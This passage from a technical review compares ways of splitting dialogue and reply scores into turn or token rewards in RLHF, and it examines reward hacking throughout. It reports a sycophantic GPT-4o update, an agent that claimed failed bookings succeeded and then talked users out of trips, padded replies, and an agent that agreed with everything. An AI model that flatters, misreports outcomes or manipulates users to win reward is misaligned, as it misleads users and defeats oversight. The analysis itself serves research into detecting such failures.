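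OpenAI's tests of behaviour had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the measurements and released it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. Neither statement reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would show how much that signal contributed.

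The cases from Williams and colleagues and from OpenAI both show what optimising momentary approval can do, although neither involved splitting a session score. A smile used as a turn reward is also momentary approval. GELI fits the session score as well, but this is a weak restraint, because a flattering remark could keep its high reward while lower rewards on other turns accounted for any fall in the rating.

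### A language model's idea of a good turn

Replacing the smile detector with a language model removes one crude rule but introduces other assumptions. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* instructs o3-mini to look for "salient, important" utterances, which favours remarks that stand out in a transcript. A patient pause or a brief "mhm" may matter to the listener but is easy to overlook in text. The paper considers it a strength that its method discounts fillers such as "Mhm" and "Okay".

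The paper also acknowledges that small changes in the prompt can significantly change the turn rewards, so the division depends partly on the prompt's wording. A developer could measure this by rewording the prompt several times and comparing the resulting turn rankings. If the rankings disagree, averaging them would remove some of the noise. As with Sotopia-RL's attributions, the rankings could agree and still be wrong.

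The model's scores depend partly on its training data, which may omit the customs of particular groups or settings. A model that scores directness as rude could penalise a remark that both speakers took as friendly. An agent trained on these rewards would then learn the standard of politeness they reflect, even where the people who gave the ratings had a different one.

Pang and colleagues judged which of two replies was better in 200 pairs and compared their answers with those of crowdworkers and GPT-3.5. The crowdworkers gave the same answer 86% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 64.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 picked the opposite reply in 14% of cases, compared with 6.5% for the crowdworkers. It called 17% of the pairs ties, while the researchers called 31.5% ties. A decomposer with this tendency would assign different rewards to turns that people consider equally good. These figures are a reason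 to check a decomposer, but not an estimate of its error today, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and newer models may agree with people more often.

The multimodal version of LLM-GELI uses evidence about the listener to try to correct the model's preferences, but it loses much of this evidence in processing. Averaging over an utterance almost erases a brief smile during a long remark. Some measurements are rough even before averaging, such as gaze, which the software estimates by counting white pixels. The written descriptions may also distort ambiguous or conflicting signals, according to the paper.

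The final step removes whatever the words cannot predict. The small reward model learns the language model's shares y from text alone, and squared error leads it towards the average share for a given text. The variation in the shares has two parts,

Var(y) = Var(E[y | text]) + E[Var(y | text)].

A text-only reward model can reproduce only the part of a turn's reward that can be predicted from the words. Suppose a question about college gets a share of +2 when asked warmly and −2 when asked coldly, and both happen equally often. If the transcripts look the same, the model's best prediction is zero for both. The same limit applies to the smiles that GELI uses as a cue.

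The weak link between multimodal LLM-GELI's rewards and happy faces fits this explanation, although the information could have disappeared before the final step.

The loss is only partly harmful. A text-only agent cannot control tone of voice, so a reward that depends on tone is of no use to it. But the agent may learn to avoid a good question because the people in the recordings asked it badly.

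### Do several cues protect one another?

Cues carry information that a session score lacks, because a smile or an irritated reply follows a particular remark. Crowdworkers preferred the replies produced using three of Pang and colleagues' cues by 8 to 12 points. Those leads may be slightly too high, because the researchers collected a second batch of comparisons only for the more promising cues. Abandoning cues would mean either going back to splitting the session score almost equally among turns or collecting ratings of individual turns.

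It also seems reasonable that several cues together should be harder to exploit than one. With n cues whose errors are independent and as variable as the true value, the correlation between their average and the true value is

√(n / (n + 1)).

It rises from 0.71 for one cue to 0.89 for four. When the developer averages four cues, an agent that exploits one of them also gains only a quarter as much.

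However, the agent gets the full gain from anything that raises all four at once. A single compliment can lead to smiles, nods, a pleasant voice and positive words. LLM-GELI's list of 17 features includes both a smile detector and an estimate of happiness from the face, which are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Jaques and colleagues used a related safeguard, taking the lowest of several reward estimates from one network. This protects against uncertain estimates, but not against an error they all share.

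Pang and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. When a turn counted as good only if the user's reply was joyful and at least five words long, the chatbot's controversial replies fell to 8.5%, from 19% with the length cue alone, because provocation seldom makes people joyful. Off-topic replies that sought information stayed at 8%, since a pleasant question can satisfy both conditions. Insincere replies made up 19% with the length cue alone and 22.5% with joy added, a difference that could be due to chance.

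Meta's results are less encouraging, because the goodbyes appeared despite separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. This may be partly because each reward had its own set of prompts. No helpfulness score counted against an unnecessary goodbye on the prompts used for the hearts reward. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update describes another way combined rewards can fail, in which new signals weaken an older one that had been preventing a problem.

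Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A goodbye could then earn the reward when the user was ready to leave, but not in answer to a greeting. This should work better than a weighted sum, in which enough hearts can make up for an unhelpful reply. It still depends on the helpfulness score being low for bad replies that are predicted to earn hearts.

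Williams and colleagues similarly used GPT-4o-mini to screen conversations and removed the harmful ones from training. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task, the agent stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, and the filter often missed this.

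## Dense and sparse rewards from the same judge

Unlike an agent trained on session scores, an agent trained on smiles gets a reward at every turn, and the reward comes from a different judge. If it behaves badly, either difference could be the cause. A fairer test keeps the same judge and changes only the timing. One agent receives the judge's score at the end, and another receives the same score in pieces that add up to it.

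In this test Σr equals Ŝ exactly, so splitting the score doesn't add its usual error, and both agents have the same best policy. Splitting can therefore matter only by changing what an agent learns before training stops.

Four methods come close to this test. They all divide the score of a single reply among its tokens, phrases or segments, and the judge is a reward model trained on choices between whole replies. A higher reward in these experiments is weak evidence for or against extra reward hacking, because spreading the score often makes training more effective. An agent that learns faster also reaches the declining part of Gao and colleagues' curve sooner, even if spreading creates no new way to exploit the reward model. A fair comparison therefore also needs the KL divergence, reply length and a measure of quality that does not come from the reward model.

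### Shares based on attention

When a reward model reads a reply, its attention weights determine how strongly each token feeds into the result. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to share out the score. They take the weights from the model's last layer and rescale them to sum to one over the reply. If the reply scores R, token i earns

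r_i = α_i · R,

where α_i is its weight. In a reply that scores 6, a word with a quarter of the attention earns 1.5 points. The method, called Attention Based Credit (ABC), needs almost no extra computation. Attention weights are never negative, however, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. An insult in an otherwise good reply would earn points, and many of them if the reward model attended to it closely.

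Chan and colleagues compared ABC with an end-only reward and with equal shares for every token, keeping the total reward, the KL target and the PPO settings the same. In single-turn dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average reward during training was 5.78 with the end-only reward, 6.44 with equal shares and 6.55 with ABC. Equal shares produced about 86% of ABC's gain over the end-only reward without any information about which words mattered. In summarisation, the three methods were within one another's margins of error. For film reviews that had to sound positive, the average was 7.21 with the end-only reward, 6.60 with equal shares and 8.32 with ABC. When the reviews had to be 140 to 160 tokens long, training with the end-only reward often reached a good policy and then lost it, while all the versions that spread the reward across tokens stayed stable.

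A language model judge preferred ABC's dialogue replies to the end-only agent's 69% of the time. Chan and colleagues do not report the replies' length, so some of the preference may reflect longer answers. ABC also earned more reward than end-only training at almost every KL divergence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that exploited the reward model's errors efficiently would also earn a high reward close to the starting policy. Chan and colleagues saw no additional over-optimisation but say they did not explore the question fully.

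### Why hindsight can favour longer replies

Chan and colleagues argue that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged because it is a form of potential-based shaping. They are right that the best policy is unchanged, because the total reward is correct for every reply. But the shaping theorem requires a potential computed from the text so far, and theirs uses the final score and the final attention weights, which exist only once the reply is complete.

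The difference matters because PPO credits a token only with rewards from its own position onwards. Leaving out earlier rewards is safe if later tokens cannot affect them. With ABC or equal shares, later tokens can affect earlier rewards, because the score of the finished reply determines the reward for its first word.

Suppose the reward model gives 6 points to a reply of 100 tokens and 6 to one of 200, and the two replies share their first 50 tokens. With equal shares, the rewards still to come at token 51 are

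6 × 50/100 = 3 and 6 × 150/200 = 4.5.

Training therefore favours the longer continuation, although both replies have the same total reward. When the score is negative, it favours the shorter one. This bias comes purely from spreading the score, and checking that the rewards add up to the score would not detect it.

We don't know whether this affected the published results. Any effect should be small for ABC if most of the attention falls near the end of a reply, because ABC then resembles a reward given only at the end. In an example from the later work on Shapley values, ABC did give much of the credit to the final full stop.

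### Changes in the running score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid this problem by scoring the reply after every token. A token earns the change in the score,

r_t = R(x, y_≤t) − R(x, y_≤t−1),

where x is the prompt and y_≤t the reply up to token t. If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when a reply opens with "Yes", that word earns 0.5. This is RUDDER's rule, so the rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same whatever the agent writes, so it does not change which reply is best.

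RED, though, uses an ordinary reward model instead of training a forecaster. The model learned from complete replies, so it may score half a sentence badly. Li and colleagues showed 20 people a set of replies with their token rewards, and the participants called 97% of the reward sequences reasonable. The researchers didn't compare these with shuffled rewards, so it is hard to know how demanding this check was.

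Li and colleagues prove that RED leaves a token's advantage unchanged. PPO learns from the advantage, which is how much better a choice is than the agent's average choice at that point. With perfect estimates of future reward, RED and end-only training would therefore make the same updates. In practice the estimates start out poor, and PPO gives distant rewards less direct weight. At the setting used for RED, the weight falls by 5% per token, so a reward 100 tokens away counts directly for only 0.6% of its value, and the agent has to learn about the rest through its estimates.

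RED can therefore encourage a word that raises the score now but lowers it 100 tokens later, until the estimates account for the later drop. It falls between whole-conversation and turn-by-turn training, even though its rewards add up to the correct total.

Li and colleagues tested how much the token rewards matter by adding random noise to them and correcting the total at the last token. RED still beat the end-only reward when the noise varied as much as the rewards. This supports the idea that an exact total limits the harm from poorly assigned credit. But random noise averages out over many replies, whereas an agent could learn from a consistent error, such as a score that jumps after every compliment and falls back later.

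Agents trained with RED earned higher rewards than those trained with ordinary PPO on both question answering and summarisation, with all three base models. ABC earned lower rewards than ordinary PPO in every comparison, which suggests that its advantage in the original experiments depended on the setting. The RED agents also moved further from the starting policy than the PPO agents, and Li and colleagues found that higher rewards generally went with larger KL divergences. Their comparison therefore does not separate the effect of spreading the score from the effect of more optimisation.

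### Shapley values over phrases

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the score among the pieces of a reply using Shapley values, which SAVOIR uses to value whole utterances. SCAR needs no simulated continuations, because it only runs the reward model on the reply with some pieces blanked out. The pieces' values add up to the score of the full reply.

The local rewards can be negative, unlike attention weights. In a review describing scenes that were "disturbing to sit through" but led to a "powerful and moving story", several words in the first phrase received negative rewards, while "powerful" received 2.2 and "moving" 4.0. The reward model had to score text full of gaps, which it was not trained on.

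Valuing single tokens this way is slow, so Cao and colleagues group words into grammatical phrases, or into whole sentences for longer replies, and treat distant groups as single blocks. On one summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 7 GPU hours with phrases and 48 with tokens.

SCAR raised the test reward from 6.86 to 9.27 for film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries and from 6.93 to 7.31 for instructions. Model judges preferred its summaries to those of the agent rewarded only at the end 61% of the time, and its answers to instructions 56% of the time. Reviews were capped at 24 tokens and summaries at 53, so length probably explains little of the gain on those tasks. Answers to instructions could run to 256 tokens, so the hindsight bias could have a larger effect on them, since Shapley values also depend on the finished reply.

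Cao and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence for the reviews and conclude that SCAR's gains are genuine because its curve is better. The plot cannot show this, because the reward model supplied the scores, as it did with ABC.

### How much quality the extra reward brings

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference in reward between two replies to predict how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. As a rough check, the table compares this prediction with how often the model judges preferred that reply, counting ties as half. Each row compares a spread reward with an end-only reward from the same reward model.

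| Method and task | Gain in reward | Implied preference | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, dialogue | 0.77 | 68% | 69% |
| SCAR, instructions | 0.38 | 59% | 56% |
| SCAR, summaries | 2.75 | 94% | 61% |
| RED, questions, LLaMA-7B | 2.02 | 88% | 57% |
| RED, questions, Llama 3 8B | 1.66 | 84% | 56% |
| RED, summaries, LLaMA-7B | 0.004 | 50% | 54% |
| RED, summaries, Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 53% | 53% |

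The formula predicts the judges' preferences well for small gains in reward, but for gains above 1.5 points the preferences are much weaker than it predicts. This is partly because the calculation uses average rewards, which overstates the preference when gains vary between replies. An inconsistent judge also gives preferences closer to 50%. For ABC, the gain is also an average over training, not a final score.

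The question-answering rows are the most informative because GPT-4 both produced the rankings used to train the reward model and served as the judge, much like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Although the reward model had learned to imitate GPT-4, its scores showed a much larger improvement than GPT-4's own judgments did.

End-only training had the same problem, so this doesn't show that spreading the reward caused it. With LLaMA-7B, the reward model scored the end-only agent's answers above the starting model's 91% of the time. In GPT-4's comparisons, the end-only agent's answers won 33.5% of the time and lost 31.5%, almost no improvement by this measure. RED's answers won 59.5% and lost 20.5% against the starting model's. RED reached both a higher reward and higher quality, so on this model it seems to have reduced the mismatch between them.

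With Llama 3, RED raised the reward by 1.66 points over ordinary PPO, but the margin by which GPT-4 preferred the agent to the starting model rose only from 12.5 to 13 percentage points. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 still preferred RED to ordinary PPO by 12 points. Judging from the percentages, each evaluation probably used about 200 comparisons, so the standard error of this 12-point margin is about 6 points.

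Li and colleagues also asked 20 people to choose the best of three replies and let them pick more than one. For questions, they chose RED's reply 42% of the time and the ordinary PPO agent's 23.5%. For summaries, the figures were 46.5% and 36.5%. Each participant saw ten questions, and if everyone saw the same ten, the result depends on very few prompts. It is still useful evidence that RED's extra reward brought some real improvement.

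### Segments and the length of replies

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a new reward model to score short segments. A segment begins wherever the language model's prediction of the next token is especially uncertain, since words within a phrase are usually easier to predict than the start of a new one. They train the reward model on people's choices between whole replies, so that the replies' average segment scores predict which one people preferred.

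The policy, however, maximises the sum of the segment rewards, which again favours padding. To counter this, Yin and colleagues subtract from each segment's reward the usual reward at its relative position in the reply, then divide by the usual spread. Without this step, replies grew from 2,257 characters to 2,446, and the win rate fell from 31.1% to 19.6%. These win rates are adjusted for length and come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares each reply with a reference model's.

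One comparison used the same reward model for two agents. The agent that received the average segment reward at the end had a win rate of 27.2%, and its replies averaged 2,079 characters. The agent that received segment rewards spread over the text had a win rate of 31.1%, and its replies were about 9% longer. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the second agent scored higher with slightly shorter replies. The rewards differed in more than timing, because the first agent received an average and the second a normalised sum.

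A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of timing. Yin and colleagues gave a segment's reward either all at once, with zeros for its remaining tokens, or divided evenly among its tokens, keeping the total the same. Replies averaged 2,666 characters with the lump reward and 2,257 with the even split. The even split had the higher length-corrected win rate, 31.1% against 26.0%, but the uncorrected rates were equal. On Arena-Hard, where the reported win rate is not corrected for length, the lump reward had the higher rate, 39.1% against 34.0%.

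Changing only where the reward fell altered the length of replies by nearly a fifth. The denser reward produced shorter replies, whereas the hindsight argument predicts longer ones for positive scores, so length has to be measured in each case. These benchmarks measure quality separately from the reward model, though not by human judgment. Yin and colleagues compare the agents by benchmark results and length, but do not relate these to reward or KL divergence.

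They also tried scoring segments with an ordinary reward model trained on whole replies. Replies shrank to 691 characters, and the win rate fell below the untrained model's, probably because unfinished text scores badly and each additional segment therefore lowers the total reward. RED also scores unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, but it uses only the change from one score to the next, so the low intermediate scores cancel.

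### When the local reward has its own model

The results look worse when a separate model supplies the local rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the model that ended up repeating identical critiques received both a process reward and an outcome reward, and its outcome reward fell. In a 2026 experiment with video-editing agents, the outcome reward declined after the 30th training update, until the developers reduced the weight on the process reward to zero. The timing suggests that the process reward caused the decline.

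An agent that receives both local and outcome rewards can trade one for the other. If the local reward has a weight of 0.5, a habit that adds 1 point of local reward raises the total reward as long as it lowers the outcome reward by less than half a point. Redistributing one judge's score prevents this trade over a whole reply, because any points added in one place have to come off elsewhere.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) has the clearest measurement of the decline, although the agent in that experiment trained on the process reward alone. Choudhury tested the method, AgentPRM, on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent plays thousands of games, and an action's score is the average final result of the games in which the agent took that action in the same situation. A process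 reward model learns to predict these scores, and the agent trains on its predictions turn by turn.

If the predictions were perfect, this would be the correct reward for turn-by-turn training under the policy that played the games. A 3-billion-parameter agent improved from 65% success to 88% over three rounds, each with a new process reward model. But the predictions could fail within a round. In a test with a process reward model trained on 10,000 games, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 steps, while the process reward kept rising.

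Choudhury also trained several process reward models on different parts of the data. Their scores all kept rising, so the ensemble did not reveal the decline in success. The models probably shared the same errors, as several cues for one turn can. Choudhury leaves open how to detect the decline without measuring success directly. The experiment did not include an agent trained only on an end reward, so it shows that a learned local reward can be hacked but not how much worse it is than an end-only reward.

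In a less clear case, Li and colleagues used two judges, one for helpfulness and one for harm. They spread both scores with RED and trained on half the difference between them. Under one training algorithm, the helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe replies fell from 44% to 37%. The combined reward also fell, so this was an optimisation failure, not reward hacking. With PPO and the same combined reward, spreading the scores made replies safer.

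### Reducing or withholding the local reward

One remedy, used to train the video-editing agents, is to lower the weight on the local reward as training proceeds. The local reward can guide the agent early on, when success is rare, and the outcome reward has more influence later.

To see what the weight controls, let O be 1 for success and 0 for failure, let P be a local reward between 0 and 1, and let w be its weight. Suppose the best available policy succeeds with probability p*. A policy that maximises the average of O + wP must earn at least p*, and at most w of this can come from the local reward. Its success rate is therefore at least

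p* − w.

With p* = 0.9 and w = 0.5, success could fall as low as 40%. As w approaches zero, the guaranteed minimum approaches p*. However, the agent may keep a harmless-looking habit such as padding if the outcome reward gives it no reason to stop. The developer also has to track the outcome to know when to lower the weight.

The other remedy is to pay the local reward only when the outcome is good, so that the agent maximises O(1 + wP). The same argument gives a success rate of at least

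p*/(1 + w),

or 60% in the example. This is better than 40%, and no failed attempt can earn anything. But an agent can still accept a few more failures in exchange for a higher local reward on its successes. If the local reward grows with length, P has no upper limit and the guarantee disappears.

The experiments are consistent with this limit. In *ScalePRM*, solutions still grew longer when the credit for each step depended on the overall verdict. Adding outcome rewards does not fully solve the problem either, since training in PURE could collapse even with ground-truth answers.

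Both remedies are harder to apply to conversations. A conversation has no clear success or failure, so a developer would have to choose what session score counts as good. People would also have to rate the practice conversations, or a reward model would have to predict their ratings. The agent could learn to exploit that model too.

### One judge or two

Dividing one judge's score appears less risky than adding a separate local reward. With ABC, RED and SCAR, agents that earned more reward than agents rewarded only at the end also did at least as well when model judges compared the two directly. With separately learned process rewards, the local reward rose while the outcome got worse.

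The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the two groups of experiments measured different things. The studies of process rewards tracked the outcome during training, which revealed the decline. The studies that divided one score mainly compared the quality of finished agents, so they could have missed a peak and decline during training. They were also designed to show that a new method works, so there was little reason to train past the best point.

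ABC, RED and SCAR score each new reply as a whole and then divide that score, so the total stays tied to the judge. GELI, which splits session scores, fits its turn rewards to the totals of recorded conversations. For a new conversation, however, it never computes an undivided score that the turn rewards must match, so in this respect it is closer to AgentPRM. A developer could get the stronger guarantee by training a reward model on whole conversations, scoring each new conversation with it, and dividing the result.

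None of these papers reports the experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers would train three agents on multi-turn conversations, using one reward model that scores whole conversations. The first agent would receive the score at the end, the second would receive the same score spread over its turns, and the third would receive the score at the end plus rewards from a separate local judge. Training would continue well past the point where quality peaks. People, or a gold model standing in for them, would rate all three agents at equal KL divergences, and the researchers would also record how long the conversations had become.

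## Dialogue agents trained on split session scores

Researchers have trained and evaluated dialogue agents using four of the score-splitting methods: GELI, LLM-GELI, Sotopia-RL and SAVOIR. Crowd workers rated the GELI and LLM-GELI agents, while GPT-4o supplied most of the scores for the other two. A fifth agent, trained only on RRD's split, became clearly worse at conversation in a way that resembles reward hacking.

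### How people rated GELI

Lee and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with PPO, once for each reward model. They took 300 moments from CANDOR conversations and had every agent write the next reply. Crowd workers read the conversation so far and six unlabelled replies, one of which was the real reply from the recording. For each of eight questions, the workers ticked every reply that qualified.

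A year later, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* asked new raters the same questions and added two LLM-GELI agents. The table shows the percentage of replies whose author raters would talk to again, and the percentage that made sense.

| Source of the reply | Talk again, 2024 | Talk again, 2025 | Makes sense, 2024 | Makes sense, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the recording | 17 | 8 | 85 | 79 |
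| Untrained Llama 2 | 28 | 16 | 80 | 94 |
| RRD | 11 | 2 | 69 | 69 |
| Listener's face alone | 26 | 9 | 90 | 90 |
| GELI | 42 | 23 | 81 | 87 |
| LLM-GELI, text only | – | 20 | – | 94 |
| LLM-GELI, multimodal | – | 21 | – | 95 |

In 2024 GELI led the untrained model by 14 percentage points, about three and a half standard errors if the ratings are independent. The standard error covers chance variation in the choice of replies but not in training, because there was only one training run.

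The 2025 ratings do not fill this gap, because the new raters almost certainly judged the same trained agents as in 2024. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* comes from four of GELI's five authors, and several of its sample replies from the RRD and GELI agents match the 2024 samples word for word.

Percentages from the 2024 and 2025 studies are hard to compare. On SODA, a collection of short dialogues written by GPT-3.5, raters were willing to talk to the untrained model again 66% of the time in 2024 but 5% of the time in 2025. Only comparisons within a single study are very informative. In the 2025 study, GELI's replies made sense less often than the untrained model's and were less fluent (84% against 92%).

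GELI's lead may be partly due to its longer replies. In the nine CANDOR examples published in 2025, replies average about 9 words for the RRD agent, 16 for the untrained model and 39 for GELI. Raters also liked GELI's replies most and the RRD agent's least. Raters were told not to judge by length alone, but a longer reply has more chances to be interesting or warm. Nine examples are too few to show whether length affected the ratings, and neither study reports average lengths or corrects for them.

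### The agent that agrees with everything

The RRD agent answers almost everything with vague enthusiasm. When one user says the police are about to issue a citation because the user's daughter has missed online classes, the agent replies, "Absolutely, I, totally, you, like, totally, agree with you, man." When another user mentions being turned down for a paid website test, the agent says "it's totally legit and not a scam at all", although nobody had suggested a scam. It responds to a long discussion of what makes a good ride-service driver with "Totally, like, for sure" and a few similar words.

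All nine CANDOR replies published for RRD in 2025 contain "totally" or "totes", while none of the untrained model's replies to the same conversations do. The prompt asked for a polite, kind reply of under 100 words, and many of the RRD replies break off in the middle or contain scraps of these instructions, such as "(100 w)" or "(polite and kind)".

This looks like behaviour that splitting a session score might encourage. Agreement is common in pleasant conversations and fits almost any context, so a reward model could learn to score it highly. Lee and colleagues also report a "GELI score" for each agent, which appears to be the average score from GELI's reward model. The RRD agent scored 0.507 and the untrained model 0.493, even though people rated the RRD agent lower on all eight questions.

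Lee and colleagues conclude that session scores alone, or facial expressions alone, contain too little signal to train a better agent. They do not describe their results as reward hacking. That explanation is an inference from their tables and sample replies, and the two scores support it only weakly.

The RRD agent trained on RRD's reward model, not GELI's, which weakens this comparison. No table compares its replies with the untrained model's under RRD's reward model. The difference of 0.014 is also small. If scores vary as much between these replies as GELI's turn rewards usually do, the standard error of a difference between two sets of 300 replies is about 0.023, so the RRD agent's apparent advantage could easily be chance.

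People rated the RRD agent much lower than the untrained model, but GELI's reward model did not score it lower. Lee and colleagues note that, in a recorded conversation, the reward model gave low scores to repetitions and to fillers such as "mhm". It apparently did not give a low score to a reply made up of "totally" and "for sure". A policy that drifted into such replies while training on GELI's rewards would receive little penalty.

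### Shortcut, noise or failed training

If the agent did learn a shortcut, RRD's reward model must have learned from the recordings that agreeable remarks go with high session scores. People who are enjoying themselves often agree with each other. RRD also pushes turn rewards towards equality, so fillers get almost as much credit as the remarks that made the conversation enjoyable. The agent would then have learned to use the most agreeable words available everywhere.

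Magnified noise could have produced the same result. RRD's turn rewards had a variance of only 0.023, and part of that presumably depends on the conversation so far, which the agent cannot change. That leaves little variation to distinguish a good reply from a bad one. The training settings include score normalisation, which usually subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. This would multiply differences between replies by about 6.6 for RRD, compared with 3.6 for GELI. Meaningless differences would then affect the policy as strongly as meaningful ones do with a better reward model.

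Noise of this kind can still produce consistent behaviour. A trained reward model is a fixed function, so if it happens to score "totally" slightly too high, it does so in every conversation. PPO can exploit this error as thoroughly as it exploits a real pattern in the data. Both explanations therefore involve reward hacking in the broad sense. They differ in whether the error came from how RRD split the session scores or from chance details of one reward model.

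The training may also have failed. Broken words, stuttering and leaked instructions suggest a damaged language model more than one that learned to flatter well, and a policy that collapses during reinforcement learning often ends up repeating one phrase. One possible cause is the setting "gamma = 0.05". In the paper's equations, γ is the weight of the KL penalty. If the number was instead the discount factor for successive tokens, a word two tokens before the end of a reply would get only 0.25% of the reward, and training would affect little besides the ending. GELI seems to have used the same settings with better results, so the discount factor could be at most part of the explanation.

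The RRD agent's replies to SODA dialogues are some evidence against a general breakdown. In the six published examples, the agent mostly makes sense, and "totally" appears in only one. Raters in 2025 found that 93% of its SODA replies made sense. However, the 2024 figure was 47%, compared with 90% for the untrained model, and neither paper explains the difference.

The agent trained on faces alone also drifted towards short, pleasant replies such as "Yeah no worries!" and "\*nods\*", even though its reward was far from flat. In 2024, raters found its replies less specific than the untrained model's (68% against 77%). Some drift towards bland agreement can therefore occur without a flat reward, although the constant "totally" appeared only with RRD.

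The appendix of the 2024 paper shows the RRD agent's reward and KL divergence during training. A rising reward would make plain training failure less likely, but it would be consistent with either a learned shortcut or magnified noise. Neither plot includes human ratings, so they cannot show whether quality rose before it fell.

| Explanation | RRD's own score for the filler replies | New reward models trained on the same ratings | New reward models trained on shuffled ratings |
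|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shortcut | Higher than for the untrained model's replies | Agents agree with everything again | Agents do not |
| Magnified noise | Higher | Each agent has a different habit | Each agent has a different habit |
| Failed training | No higher | Replies break down whatever the reward | Replies break down whatever the reward |

The first measurement needs only the saved replies and RRD's reward model, with no new training. Shuffling the ratings among conversations removes any real link between words and scores, so a habit that still appears after shuffling cannot come from that link. Repeating the run without score normalisation would also help, because if the agent was following noise magnified by normalisation, it should then stay closer to the untrained model.

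On the published evidence, exploitation of the reward model seems a more likely explanation than failed training alone, because the replies changed in such a uniform direction. It is unclear whether the ratings led the reward model to favour agreement. Even if they did, this would not show that splitting the session score caused the problem. Neither study trained an agent on an undivided score, and a reward model that scored whole conversations might also have learned to give high scores to "totally".

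### LLM-GELI and a warning from emotional support

On CANDOR, the agents trained on session scores divided by o3-mini (LLM-GELI) did about as well as GELI. Raters were willing to talk again to the multimodal version 21% of the time and the text-only version 20%, compared with 23% for GELI and 16% for the untrained model. Both LLM-GELI agents kept most of the untrained model's sensibleness and fluency, but GELI did not. Raters found the multimodal agent's replies interesting 22% of the time, up from 9% before training.

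The gains on SODA are too small to interpret. Willingness to talk again was 5.3% for the untrained model, 6.3% for the multimodal agent and 3.7% for the text-only agent. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* marks the multimodal agent's gain as statistically significant, but the gain is one reply in a hundred and would not be significant in an ordinary comparison of two proportions.

The largest gains and the most worrying losses were on ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations. The figures are percentages of replies.

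| Rating on ESConv | Untrained | RRD | GELI | LLM-GELI, text only | LLM-GELI, multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would talk to again | 17 | 12 | 31 | 31 | 40 |
| Would make the user feel positive | 17 | 15 | 29 | 35 | 36 |
| Specific to what the user said | 89 | 64 | 85 | 75 | 76 |
| Makes sense | 92 | 62 | 92 | 83 | 77 |
| Fluent | 77 | 62 | 86 | 81 | 87 |

The multimodal agent more than doubled the share of replies that made raters want to talk again, but the share that made sense fell by 15 percentage points. With 100 samples, that fall is about three standard errors. An agent that had learned to sound warm without following the conversation would produce this pattern. The paper's discussion covers the gains but omits the falls.

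The agent may instead have lost some ability to follow other kinds of conversation, because it trained only on CANDOR, where people chat with strangers. But GELI trained on the same conversations and its replies on ESConv still made sense, so the source of the turn rewards probably matters. The published samples come from CANDOR and SODA, so readers can't check what the senseless replies on ESConv looked like. Such replies matter a good deal in emotional support, since someone in distress may be less able than a crowd worker to dismiss a warm reply that misses the point.

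### Sotopia-RL and its judge

Yu and colleagues evaluated whole dialogues in SOTOPIA's role-play scenarios, with GPT-4o judging how fully the agent achieved its goal. When GPT-4o also played the partner, Sotopia-RL scored 7.17 out of 10 on the 14 hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set of 90. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 as the agent with the same partner. Sotopia-RL's usually quoted score of 7.81 on the hard scenarios comes from conversations with a weaker partner, the model its training started from.

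Comparing versions of the agent shows what the split contributed. Rewarding every utterance with the full episode score produced a goal score of 5.61, well below the starting policy's 6.76. Crediting a single utterance with the whole score gave 6.64. Rating each utterance separately gave 7.21, with goal achievement still the only reward. Like the RRD agent on CANDOR, the agent rewarded equally for every utterance had little information about which turns mattered and ended up worse than before training.

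Adding rewards for the relationship and for gathering knowledge raised the goal score from 7.21 to 7.81. Yu and colleagues say that combining rewards this way reduces reward hacking, because an agent cannot concentrate on one narrow measure. They tested the trained agent with five partners and five language models as judges. It beat the starting policy in every case, by 0.17 to 1.48 points with different partners and by 0.86 to 1.49 points with different judges.

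The results with different partners support the combined reward. With DeepSeek-V3 as the partner, the agent trained only on the goal reward scored 5.57, below the starting policy's 6.00, while the agent trained on all three rewards scored 6.38. The combined reward seems to have made the agent less dependent on how one particular partner behaves.

Human scores are less favourable. The table includes Sotopia-π, an earlier agent that learned by imitating GPT-4o's dialogues and then its own best ones.

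| Agent | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Sotopia-RL, three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

The goal-only agent scored higher than Sotopia-π by almost the same amount with both kinds of rater, 0.37 points with GPT-4o and 0.39 with people. Adding the two extra rewards raised the GPT-4o score by another 0.60 points but the human score by only 0.09. The two sets of scores therefore moved about half a point apart, whereas one would expect them to move closer together if the extra rewards had reduced hacking.

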